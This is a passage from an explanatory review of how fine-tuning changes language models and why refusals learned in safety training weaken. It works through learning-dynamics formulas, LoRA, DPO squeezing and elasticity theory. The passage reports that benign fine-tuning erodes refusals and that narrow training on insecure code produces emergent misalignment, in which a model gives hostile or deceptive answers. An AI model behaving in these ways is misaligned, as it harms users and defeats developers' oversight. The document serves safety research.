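# How language models change during fine-tuning, and what this means for the durability of safety training

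## What fine-tuning changes and how the change is measured

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Model developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Companies may then fine-tune the assistant to write in a house style or process insurance claims. Both rounds adjust the same numbers, the model's weights, and ordinary fine-tuning has no step that protects the weights the earlier round relied on. How well a model's refusals survive further training therefore has to be tested by experiment.

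### From logits to a training step

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token $i$ with logit $z_i$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for something dangerous and the vocabulary has only three tokens. If "Sorry" has a logit of 3, "Sure" a logit of 1 and "The" a logit of 0, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Probabilities sum to one, so anything that raises the probability of "Sure" lowers the combined probability of the other two. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, and at temperature one it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities.

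Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a very large text corpus, and the result is a pretrained or base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the task of predicting tokens and changes the data. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target response $y$, and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative log-probability of the target's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{l} \log p(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

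Here $y_{<l}$ stands for the target tokens before position $l$. In the example above, the first-token loss is 2.17 for a target that opens with "Sure" and 0.17 for one that opens with "Sorry", so training makes a large correction for the first target and almost none for the second.

Ren (2025) explains in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that during training, the model predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself (teacher forcing). In use, the model continues from its own output, so on other prompts a single different opening token can lead to text unlike anything in the training set. A low training loss is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave on those prompts.

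To reduce the loss, the training program computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves all the trainable weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each step using a running record of past gradients. In practice, the program averages the loss over a batch of examples before each step. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

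Fine-tuning can be quite small in scale. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of roughly 7 billion parameters for ten epochs on sets of 1,000 examples. When they trained every weight, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32, which comes to a little over 300 updates per run. An average run took half an hour.

Training every weight is full fine-tuning. Its cost grows with the model, and each customized copy is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

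$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$. The rank $r$ is a small number, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until the first update. The method assumes that adapting a model to a task needs changes along only a few directions in each matrix. Whether LoRA and full fine-tuning produce equivalent models is a separate question. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. Researchers who compare the two at the same learning rate can therefore mistake the effect of a badly chosen rate for a property of the method.

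### The order of training, and the puzzle

Developers usually fine-tune an assistant in several rounds before deploying it. After pretraining, they run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of instructions and good answers, often followed by preference training. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. The result is called an instruct model. Safety training is any part of this process meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful conduct. It may use SFT on written refusals, preference training on safety data, or both.

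Then someone else may train the model again. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with the hardware can change them however they like. If it has not, it may still sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the new model but never sees its weights. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, the number of epochs was the only training setting the customer could choose.

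Most of this later training is benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content or intent. Much of it is also narrow fine-tuning, which uses data from a single task or domain. Two facts need explaining, because neither kind seems likely to weaken a model's refusals.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues reported for widely used instruction datasets. Fine-tuning on bad responses in one narrow field can also make a model behave harmfully or maliciously in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in models trained to write insecure code.

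Loss of refusals and emergent misalignment are easy to confuse, and a test for one can miss the other. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment may volunteer hostile or deceptive answers to ordinary open-ended questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) stresses in its review of earlier work that such a model can still refuse direct harmful requests.

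### What researchers track

Researchers track changes during fine-tuning by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at chosen steps of training. They can then compare the checkpoints' weights, their activations, and the probabilities they give to possible outputs.

Output probabilities are the closest of these measures to behaviour. A researcher can give the model a prompt with any response and read off the probability of that response, without waiting for the model to produce it. Ren uses this to track the probability of responses that never appear in the training set, such as a rephrased version of the target or the same words in scrambled order. Harada and colleagues used it to place hundreds of models on one map. They drew 150 questions from each of 13 evaluation tasks and recorded a log-likelihood for each question, giving 1,950 numbers per model, which they then reduced to two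 dimensions. *SRFT* (2025) uses a related method and locates each checkpoint by its distance, in output probabilities, from three fixed reference models. Such maps are good for finding which models are close to each other, but flattening distorts long distances, and a given distance on the map doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in behaviour.

The standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities is the KL divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens it is

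$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and grows as $p$ puts weight on tokens that $q$ considers unlikely. Suppose fine-tuning changes the three logits in the earlier example to 2, 2 and 0, so that "Sorry" and "Sure" each have a probability of 47%. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.41, and that of the old from the new is 0.32, so the result depends on which direction a paper computes. The choice of prompts to average over matters at least as much. A fine-tuned model can stay very close to the original on everyday text but differ greatly on the few prompts that the original would have refused.

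Researchers can easily compare weights before and after fine-tuning by subtracting the old matrix from the new one and measuring the size of the difference in each layer. Interpreting that difference is harder, because a small change to the weights may affect the model's outputs more than a large one.

Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token on its way to the logits, and it depends on both the weights and the prompt. Harada and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of nearly 10,000 prompts, at every layer, before and after training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the shift in activations that narrow fine-tuning produces on the training prompts with the shift on unrelated test questions. This directly tests whether fine-tuning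 changes the activations in the same way for both kinds of prompt.

Comparisons of this kind usually use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Length doesn't affect the score, so two shifts can score close to 1 even when one is a hundred times the size of the other. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) point out in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that, in a high-dimensional space, a vector can have a low similarity to every member of a set of perpendicular directions even though those directions together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector that leans equally on every axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 with each of them. A low score against each old direction therefore does not prove that a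 direction is new to the model.

### Counting harmful answers

Researchers measure harm separately from these quantities, by giving the model a set of test prompts and reporting the harmful-response rate, the share of prompts it answers harmfully. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and ran the models at temperature zero. With 330 prompts, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is more harmful than another.

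Testing at temperature zero makes results repeatable but hides gradual change. In the worked example, the probability of "Sure" quadruples before it matches that of "Sorry", and until then the model gives the same refusal every time. A sudden jump in the harmful-response rate can therefore come from a gradual change in these probabilities.

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so another language model normally grades them. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the instruction, the answer and a scoring guide, and asked it for a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. They reported the average score and the share of answers that received a 5. The average can rise a lot while the share of 5s stays the same, for example when a model's answers go from 1 to 4.

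Judge models are known to have biases. They tend to give higher marks to longer answers and to text that resembles their own, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect the result. Their scores also vary with the wording of the scoring guide and the version of the judge. Harada and colleagues graded two benchmarks with different dated versions of GPT-4o, and careful researchers name the version for this reason. Fine-tuned models are harder to grade because training can damage fluency as well as refusals. If a model agrees to help but then gives useless or garbled instructions, one scoring guide will count the answer as harmful and another as safe. To check a judge, researchers usually have people grade a sample and measure how often they agree with it. Qi and colleagues did this and also scored their models with other detection tools.

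### What each kind of study can establish

Mathematical analysis shows what must follow if certain assumptions hold. Ren's analysis of a single training step assumes that the model's outputs change linearly with its weights, and the error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The approximation is reasonable for one small step. Extending the analysis to a whole training run requires a further assumption, that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. Ren's own tests on language models only go up to about 3 billion parameters. Researchers can use this kind of theory to identify which quantities matter and predict the direction of a change, but not to calculate a commercial model's harmful-response rate.

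Behavioural experiments can show that a model's behaviour changed during fine-tuning. They can also show that the training data caused the change, if the researcher trains a second copy of the model on matched data without the suspected ingredient and repeats both runs with different random seeds. They don't identify the mechanism, and they cover only the prompts that someone thought to try.

A checkpoint study also shows the order in which changes occur. If refusals weaken before the model has learned its new task, that is evidence against any explanation in which learning the task causes the weakening. But if refusals and task performance change together, both may depend on something else. The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what a study can show. In a run like that of Harada and colleagues, with one checkpoint saved per epoch, the checkpoints can't show how a change unfolded if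 it started and finished within the first 31 updates.

Measurements inside the model help identify possible mechanisms, but on their own they are only correlations. Harada and colleagues relate the amount of weight change in each layer to the gain in benchmark accuracy. A strong correlation in some layer could mean that the layer produces the gain, or that it changes alongside whatever does.

A researcher can separate those cases only by altering the internal quantity and observing the behaviour. Shuttleworth and colleagues scale down particular directions that fine-tuning introduced into the weight matrices, then measure again how well the model predicts general text. Others add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. A strong enough edit will disrupt a model wherever it is made, so the result means little without a comparison edit of similar size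 elsewhere. If adding a vector to the model before fine-tuning makes it misbehave, that proves only that the vector is sufficient to cause misbehaviour. To show that fine-tuning works through the same direction, researchers must also show that removing it from the fine-tuned model stops the misbehaviour.

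## Mathematical analysis of a single training step

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) gives a formula for how much one gradient step on a single prompt and its target response changes a model's answer to a different prompt. The formula splits this change into three factors. One is the model's error on the trained example, and the other two determine how much that error affects the answer to the other prompt. In his thesis, Ren calls the formula the AKG decomposition and compares it to force analysis in physics, with the error as the force.

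### The three factors

Call the prompt in the training step $x_u$, its target $y_u$ and the observed prompt $x_o$, and suppose for now that every answer is one token long. Write $z(x)$ for the logits that the model computes on prompt $x$, and $J(x)$ for the matrix of their gradients, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $J(x_u)^\top G$, where $G$ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. One step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights by

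$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J(x_u)^\top G$$

If the step is small, the logits on the observed prompt move by roughly $J(x_o)\,\Delta\theta$. Substituting the first expression into the second, and converting logits to log-probabilities with one more matrix $A$, gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u), \qquad K(x_o, x_u) = J(x_o)\,J(x_u)^\top$$

$G$ is the gap between prediction and target on the trained example. For the SFT loss, it equals the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere. In the earlier example with "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", training towards "Sure" gives gaps of 0.84, −0.89 and 0.04 respectively. Because of the minus sign in the formula, the update pushes "Sorry" down and "Sure" up. As the model learns the example, the gap shrinks towards zero, and so does the example's effect on other prompts.

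Each entry of the kernel $K$ is the dot product of two gradients, one for a token's logit on the observed prompt and one for a token's logit on the trained prompt. The entry is large when both logits depend on the same weights in the same way, near zero when they depend on different weights, and negative when raising one logit lowers the other. The kernel therefore measures similarity between prompts based on the model's weights, which may not match a person's judgment of which prompts are alike. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" on images of 9s, which look similar, and barely changed the predictions for digits that look different.

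The matrix $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$ accounts for the softmax. It takes each token's logit change and subtracts the average change, weighted by the probabilities on the observed prompt. If every logit rises by the same amount, the result is zero, which is correct because the probabilities haven't changed.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Take a model that can only comply or refuse, each with a single token. On the training prompt, a harmless request, it complies with probability 0.5, and the target is to comply. On the observed prompt, a harmful request, it complies with probability 0.02. Let the kernel be 0.5 for matching tokens and zero for the rest, and let $\eta$ be 1. (Only the product of the two matters.)

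The gap is −0.5 for complying and 0.5 for refusing, so the logits on the harmful request move by +0.25 and −0.25. The difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds of complying, therefore rises by 0.5. This multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, from 0.0204 to 0.0336, and raises the probability of complying from 0.02 to about 0.033. The log-probability of complying rises by 0.49, while that of refusing falls by only 0.01. The matrix $A$ produces this asymmetry because refusing already had nearly all the probability.

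If the model already complies with the training prompt with probability 0.9, the gaps are −0.1 and 0.1. The same step then raises the log-odds of complying with the harmful request by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the probability of complying goes from 0.02 to 0.022.

Because the push shrinks with each step, repeating one example has a limited effect. If the kernel between the training prompt and itself is 1 and neither kernel changes, the model needs about 1,200 steps on that example before it is as likely to comply with the harmful request as to refuse. One step on each of eight different prompts would be enough, provided that the probability of compliance on each prompt is still 0.5 when the model trains on it.

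The example also shows why the effects of benign fine-tuning are hard to explain simply. An instruct model normally complies with harmless requests already, so its initial gap on the opening token may be small. If training on harmless data weakens refusals through this mechanism, either the kernel between harmless and harmful prompts must be large, or much of the change must come from later tokens in the response.

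### From one token to a whole response

Real responses have many tokens, and each depends on the ones before it. Ren and Sutherland deal with this by treating the prompt and the response together as the input. Because SFT uses teacher forcing, the whole sequence is known in advance and each position becomes a separate one-token problem. If $\chi_u$ is the trained prompt with its target and $\chi_o$ is the observed prompt with some response of interest, the change at the observed response's position $m$ is a sum over the target's positions $l$:

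$$[\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o)]_m \approx -\eta \sum_{l} A_m(\chi_o)\, K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u)\, G_l(\chi_u)$$

Every token in the target can therefore affect every token in the observed response. Because the kernel now depends on the responses as well as the prompts, the formula also covers how training on one answer to a question changes the probability of another answer to the same question, which the one-token version could not.

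The argument assumes a fixed training text, so Ren and Sutherland warn that it does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the model writes the text it trains on. Ren's thesis later extended the approach to one reinforcement learning method, GRPO.

Other researchers have simplified the formula to reduce the computation it requires. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses the kernel to quantify how prompts influence one another and keeps only the first token of the response. This is reasonable for refusals, which often begin with a recognisable word, but it discards the later tokens, which may matter in benign fine-tuning.

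### How probabilities rise and fall during SFT

Ren and Sutherland tested the account on six small models: four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion). They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, which pair each prompt with a preferred and a less preferred response. SFT used only the preferred response. For 500 of the training prompts, they also prepared other responses, ranging from close paraphrases to nonsense, and measured the log-probability of each response after every 25 updates. The model never trained on most of these prompt-response pairs, so any change in their log-probabilities had to come from training on other examples.

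| Response paired with a training prompt | Its log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The target | Rises throughout |
| A ChatGPT paraphrase of the target, or the less preferred response | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An answer to a question outside the training set, or an unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The target for a different training question | Rises throughout, more slowly than the target |
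| The target's words in random order | Falls throughout |

Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Training on the target response raises the probability of similar responses through the kernel, and even an unrelated sentence is similar in that it is ordinary English. But probabilities sum to one, so the target's gain also takes probability from other responses. Early in training, the gap between the model's predictions and the target is large, and the first effect is stronger. As the gap shrinks, that effect weakens, and the similar responses lose probability to the target.

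A control experiment supports this explanation. When the model was trained on the less preferred responses instead, the probability of their paraphrases fell more slowly than that of the model's original answers, and paraphrases of the preferred responses lost the advantage they had in the ordinary run. The indirect lift therefore depended on which responses the model was trained on, as the kernel account predicts.

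This explanation fits the scrambled responses less well. Ren and Sutherland expected the kernel between ordinary English and scrambled words to be almost zero, which would leave only the downward effect. But their estimates show that learning ordinary English had a large downward influence on the scrambled responses late in training, so the kernel can't be as small as they expected. A large kernel with the opposite sign would produce the same falling curve.

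The fourth row of the table shows what happens when the answer to one training question is scored as a reply to another. For example, the answer to a question about video-game releases becomes a more and more probable reply to a question about cigarette smells as training goes on. Ren and Sutherland propose this as an explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers a question with phrases or facts that belong to another. Training on the video-game question directly raises the probability of its answer, and part of that increase carries over to other questions. By contrast, answers to test questions get no direct increase because the model never trains on them, and their probability eventually falls. The rise is therefore unlikely to come only from the model learning the dataset's style.

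The evidence is still indirect because it consists of log-probabilities for text that the researchers supplied. A response can become many times more probable and still be far too improbable for the model ever to write. In one run, even the correct targets only rose from an average log-probability of about −130 to about −90 over eight epochs. Confirming the account would require letting the fine-tuned model answer freely and searching its mistakes for material from unrelated training examples. Ren and Sutherland call their explanation hypothetical. They cite earlier findings that models hallucinate more after SFT on new facts, which is consistent with borrowing but also with other explanations.

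The borrowed answers suggest one way that fine-tuning could weaken safety training. Training on a target response that opens by agreeing to help may make that response more probable after prompts it was never paired with, including prompts the model used to refuse. Ren and Sutherland did not track refusals as a separate type of response, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

### Negative gradients and the squeezing effect

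SFT only trains a model to make target text more likely, while preference training often also trains it to make other text less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Some unlearning methods, which aim to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model, also lower the probability of specific text. Lowering a token's probability amounts to taking the SFT step with its sign reversed, which researchers call a negative gradient.

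Training a model to make one token less likely can also make other tokens less likely. Ren and Sutherland analyse this in a simple classifier where training changes only the final layer. A training step changes the logit of the token being pushed down by $\eta(p - 1)$, where $p$ is that token's probability and $\eta$ combines the learning rate with the size of the input to the final layer. Every other logit rises by $\eta$ times its own token's probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training pushes down the last. With $\eta = 1$, their logits change by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95. The new probabilities are about 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01, so only the first token becomes more likely.

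The penalised token has lost about 4 percentage points and the most likely token has gained 11. The other 7 came from the second and third tokens. The logits of all three unpenalised tokens rose, but after the softmax a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than a kind of average of the logit changes over all the tokens, here 0.43, and only the most likely token's logit did. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. An SFT step towards the last token, from the same start and with the same $\eta$, does almost the reverse. It gives probabilities of roughly 0.44, 0.26, 0.12 and 0.17, so the most likely token loses probability and the second and third gain slightly.

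In this simple classifier, the probability of the punished token provably always falls, and that of the most probable other token always rises. Squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked, when the step is larger, and when the punished token was already improbable. In a simulation with 50 possible labels, pushing down one label in a nearly flat distribution spread the lost probability evenly over the others. Pushing down a label with a probability of about 0.00001 in a distribution with one dominant label raised the dominant label and lowered all the others, including some that had been fairly likely.

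Language models trained with DPO behave similarly. At the same learning rate, nearly all the responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked lost probability much faster under DPO than under SFT, and even the preferred responses eventually declined. The lost probability went to the most probable token at each position, and the total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Longer SFT before DPO made the other responses fall faster, as the analysis predicts, since SFT makes the distribution more peaked. The analysis matches these results only qualitatively, because DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and the two pushes partly cancel where the responses share the same context.

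If squeezing occurs because DPO pushes down responses that are already improbable, making those responses more probable first should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this with Qwen1.5-1.8B by including the less preferred responses in the SFT stage and then running DPO as usual. Before DPO, judge models preferred this version's answers to the standard version's 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 60%. After two epochs, Claude's figure was 52%, which is within sampling error of 50% for about 1,000 comparisons. The altered SFT stage also used twice as many training pairs, so the improvement may not be due to weaker squeezing alone.

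*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, similarly traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO is supposed to update the model less on pairs it already separates well, but the reduction is often too weak to prevent squeezing. On this view, poorly controlled negative gradients cause squeezing, and preference training can avoid it.

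Plain SFT has no punished response, so squeezing can't explain how benign SFT weakens refusals. But if a developer used DPO for safety training, squeezing may have left the model with unusually peaked probabilities before its release, and any later fine-tuning would start from those.

### Does the kernel stay stable?

The formula describes one step, so applying it to a whole run requires knowing how the kernel changes as the weights do. In the limit of an infinitely wide network with suitable random starting weights, the kernel stays constant during training, which theorists call the lazy regime. Training then becomes a linear problem with an exact solution. Language models are not infinitely wide and fine-tuning does not start from random weights, so Ren and Sutherland make the weaker assumption that the prompts a given example influences most stay the same even if the kernel changes.

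They could check this directly only on the digit classifier, where they computed the kernel between 200 images at every epoch. Its size changed a great deal, but the ranking of which digits influenced which was fairly stable after roughly the first 30 epochs. They compare fine-tuning to that later part of the run. The comparison is reasonable, but the kernel of a pretrained language model facing a new task may not be as stable as that of a classifier that has seen the same digits for hundreds of epochs.

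For a language model the direct calculation is too expensive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a billion weights, the gradient matrix for a single position has 50 trillion entries. Ren and Sutherland instead rearranged their formula to obtain a lower bound on the kernel's size:

$$\frac{\|\Delta \log \pi\|^2}{\|A\|^2\,\|G\|^2} \le \eta^2 \|K\|^2$$

Everything on the left side of the inequality can be measured during training, and the bound stayed relatively stable for each type of response. This is limited evidence that the kernel is stable, because a kernel can change considerably while a lower bound on it stays flat. The bound is also calculated from the same log-probability changes that the kernel is supposed to explain.

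*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2022) examined whether fine-tuning is close to linear by adapting the infinite-width theory to models that start from pretrained weights. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026), the 2022 paper proved that fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions. One condition is that the training data present the task as a meaningful prompt, so that the pretrained model can already interpret it to some degree. The 2022 paper's experiments also included cases where fine-tuning was not close to linear.

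Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore ask how to keep fine-tuning close to linear, instead of assuming that it is. They add a penalty to the loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$. They then compare the fine-tuned model with a linear one, whose output is the pretrained output plus its gradient times the change in the weights. After training for time $t$, the weights can have moved no further than

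$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le C\,\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

where $C$ depends on the pretrained model's error on the task and on how sharply its output responds to its weights. With a penalty, this limit never exceeds $C/\lambda$. Without one it grows in proportion to $t$. The authors also bound the gap between the outputs of the two models, but that bound keeps growing with training time even when the penalty is strong, so it gives little assurance about a very long run. The proofs assume squared-error loss, plain gradient descent and outputs that vary smoothly near the starting weights.

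Their main experiments depart from those assumptions by using the ordinary classification loss and the AdamW optimizer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, with LoRA on two tasks: judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2).

| Penalty λ | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: gap to linear model | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: gap to linear model | SST-2: accuracy |
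|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty brings the model closer to its linear version, and accuracy hardly drops until the penalty reaches 50. But on SST-2 the gap is smaller with no penalty than with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, even though the weights moved further without one. The remaining differences also aren't obviously small. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 with the strongest. For a choice between two labels, 0.54 is the divergence between a prediction made with certainty and one made with 58% confidence in the same label.

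If the kernel stayed fixed, one could compute it before training and predict how the run would go. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried this with the condition number, the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest after adding a small constant to both. A higher condition number generally went with worse results across their four tasks, but it predicted results much less well within a single task. On a set of Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. They attribute part of this to holding the added constant fixed while the number and kind of trainable weights changed.

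These are small classifiers, and their results on film reviews may not apply to refusals in a large assistant. But they show that near-linearity depends on how the model is trained. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no explicit penalty that keeps the weights near their old values.

### Where the approximation should fail

The formula is most obviously unreliable for large steps, because its error grows with the square of the learning rate. In the worked example, it is nearly exact for $\eta = 1$. For $\eta = 8$, it predicts a probability slightly above 1 of complying with the harmful request, which is impossible. The correct probability is about 0.53, even if the kernel stays constant. The error arises because the formula uses the softmax factor $A$ from the start of the step, but $A$ changes during such a large step.

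Over a long run, small steps can add up to a large change in the weights, so the kernel from the start of the run may describe the model poorly by the end. With LoRA, the kernel is certain to change somewhat, because one of the two added matrices starts at zero. At the first step, only that matrix receives a nonzero gradient, and the other contributes to the kernel only once that matrix is no longer zero.

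The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which the influence of one prompt on another depends on the dot product of their gradients. Under Adam, two prompts that share a few weights with heavily rescaled updates could affect each other much more than this dot product suggests, and part of each step comes from earlier batches.

There is also a risk of using the kernel to explain any change after the fact. If training on insecure code changes a model's answers about politics, a researcher can always say that the kernel between the two was large. That is a prediction only if someone measures the kernel, including its sign, before the training run. For their language models, Ren and Sutherland instead inferred the kernel's size from changes that had already happened.

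## Mathematical theories of why safety training is undone

The one-step formula gives the effect of one training example on another answer, but it doesn't explain why a whole run of fine-tuning on unrelated data should weaken refusals in particular. Three mathematical theories address this question. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models drift back to what they learned in pretraining because there is far more pretraining data than safety data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning moves the weights along a curved path, which bends into the few directions that safety depends on. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) starts from Ren and Sutherland's formula and splits each change in safety into a part due to the new data and a part due to the model's current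 answers.

### Elasticity

Anyone with a model that predicts text can also use it to compress text, by giving short codes to probable strings and long codes to improbable ones. The average code length is the same quantity as the training loss, apart from a change of units. Ji and colleagues therefore treat pretraining, safety training and later fine-tuning as a single task, which is to find one code for several datasets of very different sizes. They assume that all text consists of zeros and ones, so that the responses in a dataset form a branching tree, and that a model learns this tree down to some depth, with larger models reaching further. The code fits the pooled data, in which the probability of a response $j$ is an average weighted by dataset size:

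$$p_j = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, p_j^{(i)}}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Suppose the pretraining data $D_1$ is a million times larger than the alignment data $D_2$. The code then depends almost entirely on $D_1$. Now add a small third dataset $D_3$, which stands for later fine-tuning. The main theorem compares how quickly the fit to the other two datasets changes as $D_3$ grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

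$\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure the fit to the pretraining and alignment data, and $\Theta$ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The result holds when $k$ is very large and $l$ is very small. In the example, the fit to the alignment data changes about a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, up to that constant factor. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on every spring, but the weakest one stretches furthest, and a small dataset behaves like a weak spring.

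The proof pools the datasets, but developers train on them one after another. Because pooling ignores order, the theorem would give the same result if the safety data came first and the pretraining data last. A model trained in stages usually fits its most recent data best, and the theorem does not account for this.

The proof also relies on a strong assumption about the data. Ji and colleagues assume that the probabilities of all possible responses down to a given depth, each measured relative to the average, follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and many are rare. They give the distribution the same parameters in all three datasets, and they name this choice as the main limitation of their theory. A Pareto distribution is plausible for web text but less so for safety data, where a few stock refusals may account for many of the responses. There is also no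 obvious reason for the parameters to match across datasets.

The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent, which may be a more serious problem. Refusals and harmful answers to the same requests directly conflict, and independent datasets can't represent that. The theorem therefore depends on the size of the fine-tuning data but not its content. Under the theorem, fine-tuning on a thousand recipes should harm safety as much as fine-tuning on a thousand sets of instructions for making weapons.

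The sign of the result is also a problem. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma_i$ as a constant minus the code length, so a longer code gives a smaller value. But they interpret a rise in $\gamma_i$ as a worse fit, and in their theorem the values for the pretraining data and the alignment data both rise. By their own definition, a small amount of new data would therefore improve both fits. This is plausible for the alignment data, because mixing independent text into a pool that one dataset dominates makes the pool more even, and a more even code wastes less space on text it wasn't designed for. But the theory requires the fit to get worse, so the case for elasticity rests on the experiments.

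### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test whether models resist moving away from their pretrained state, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on the datasets Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (safety data). They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and had each checkpoint answer new prompts. Then they trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa.

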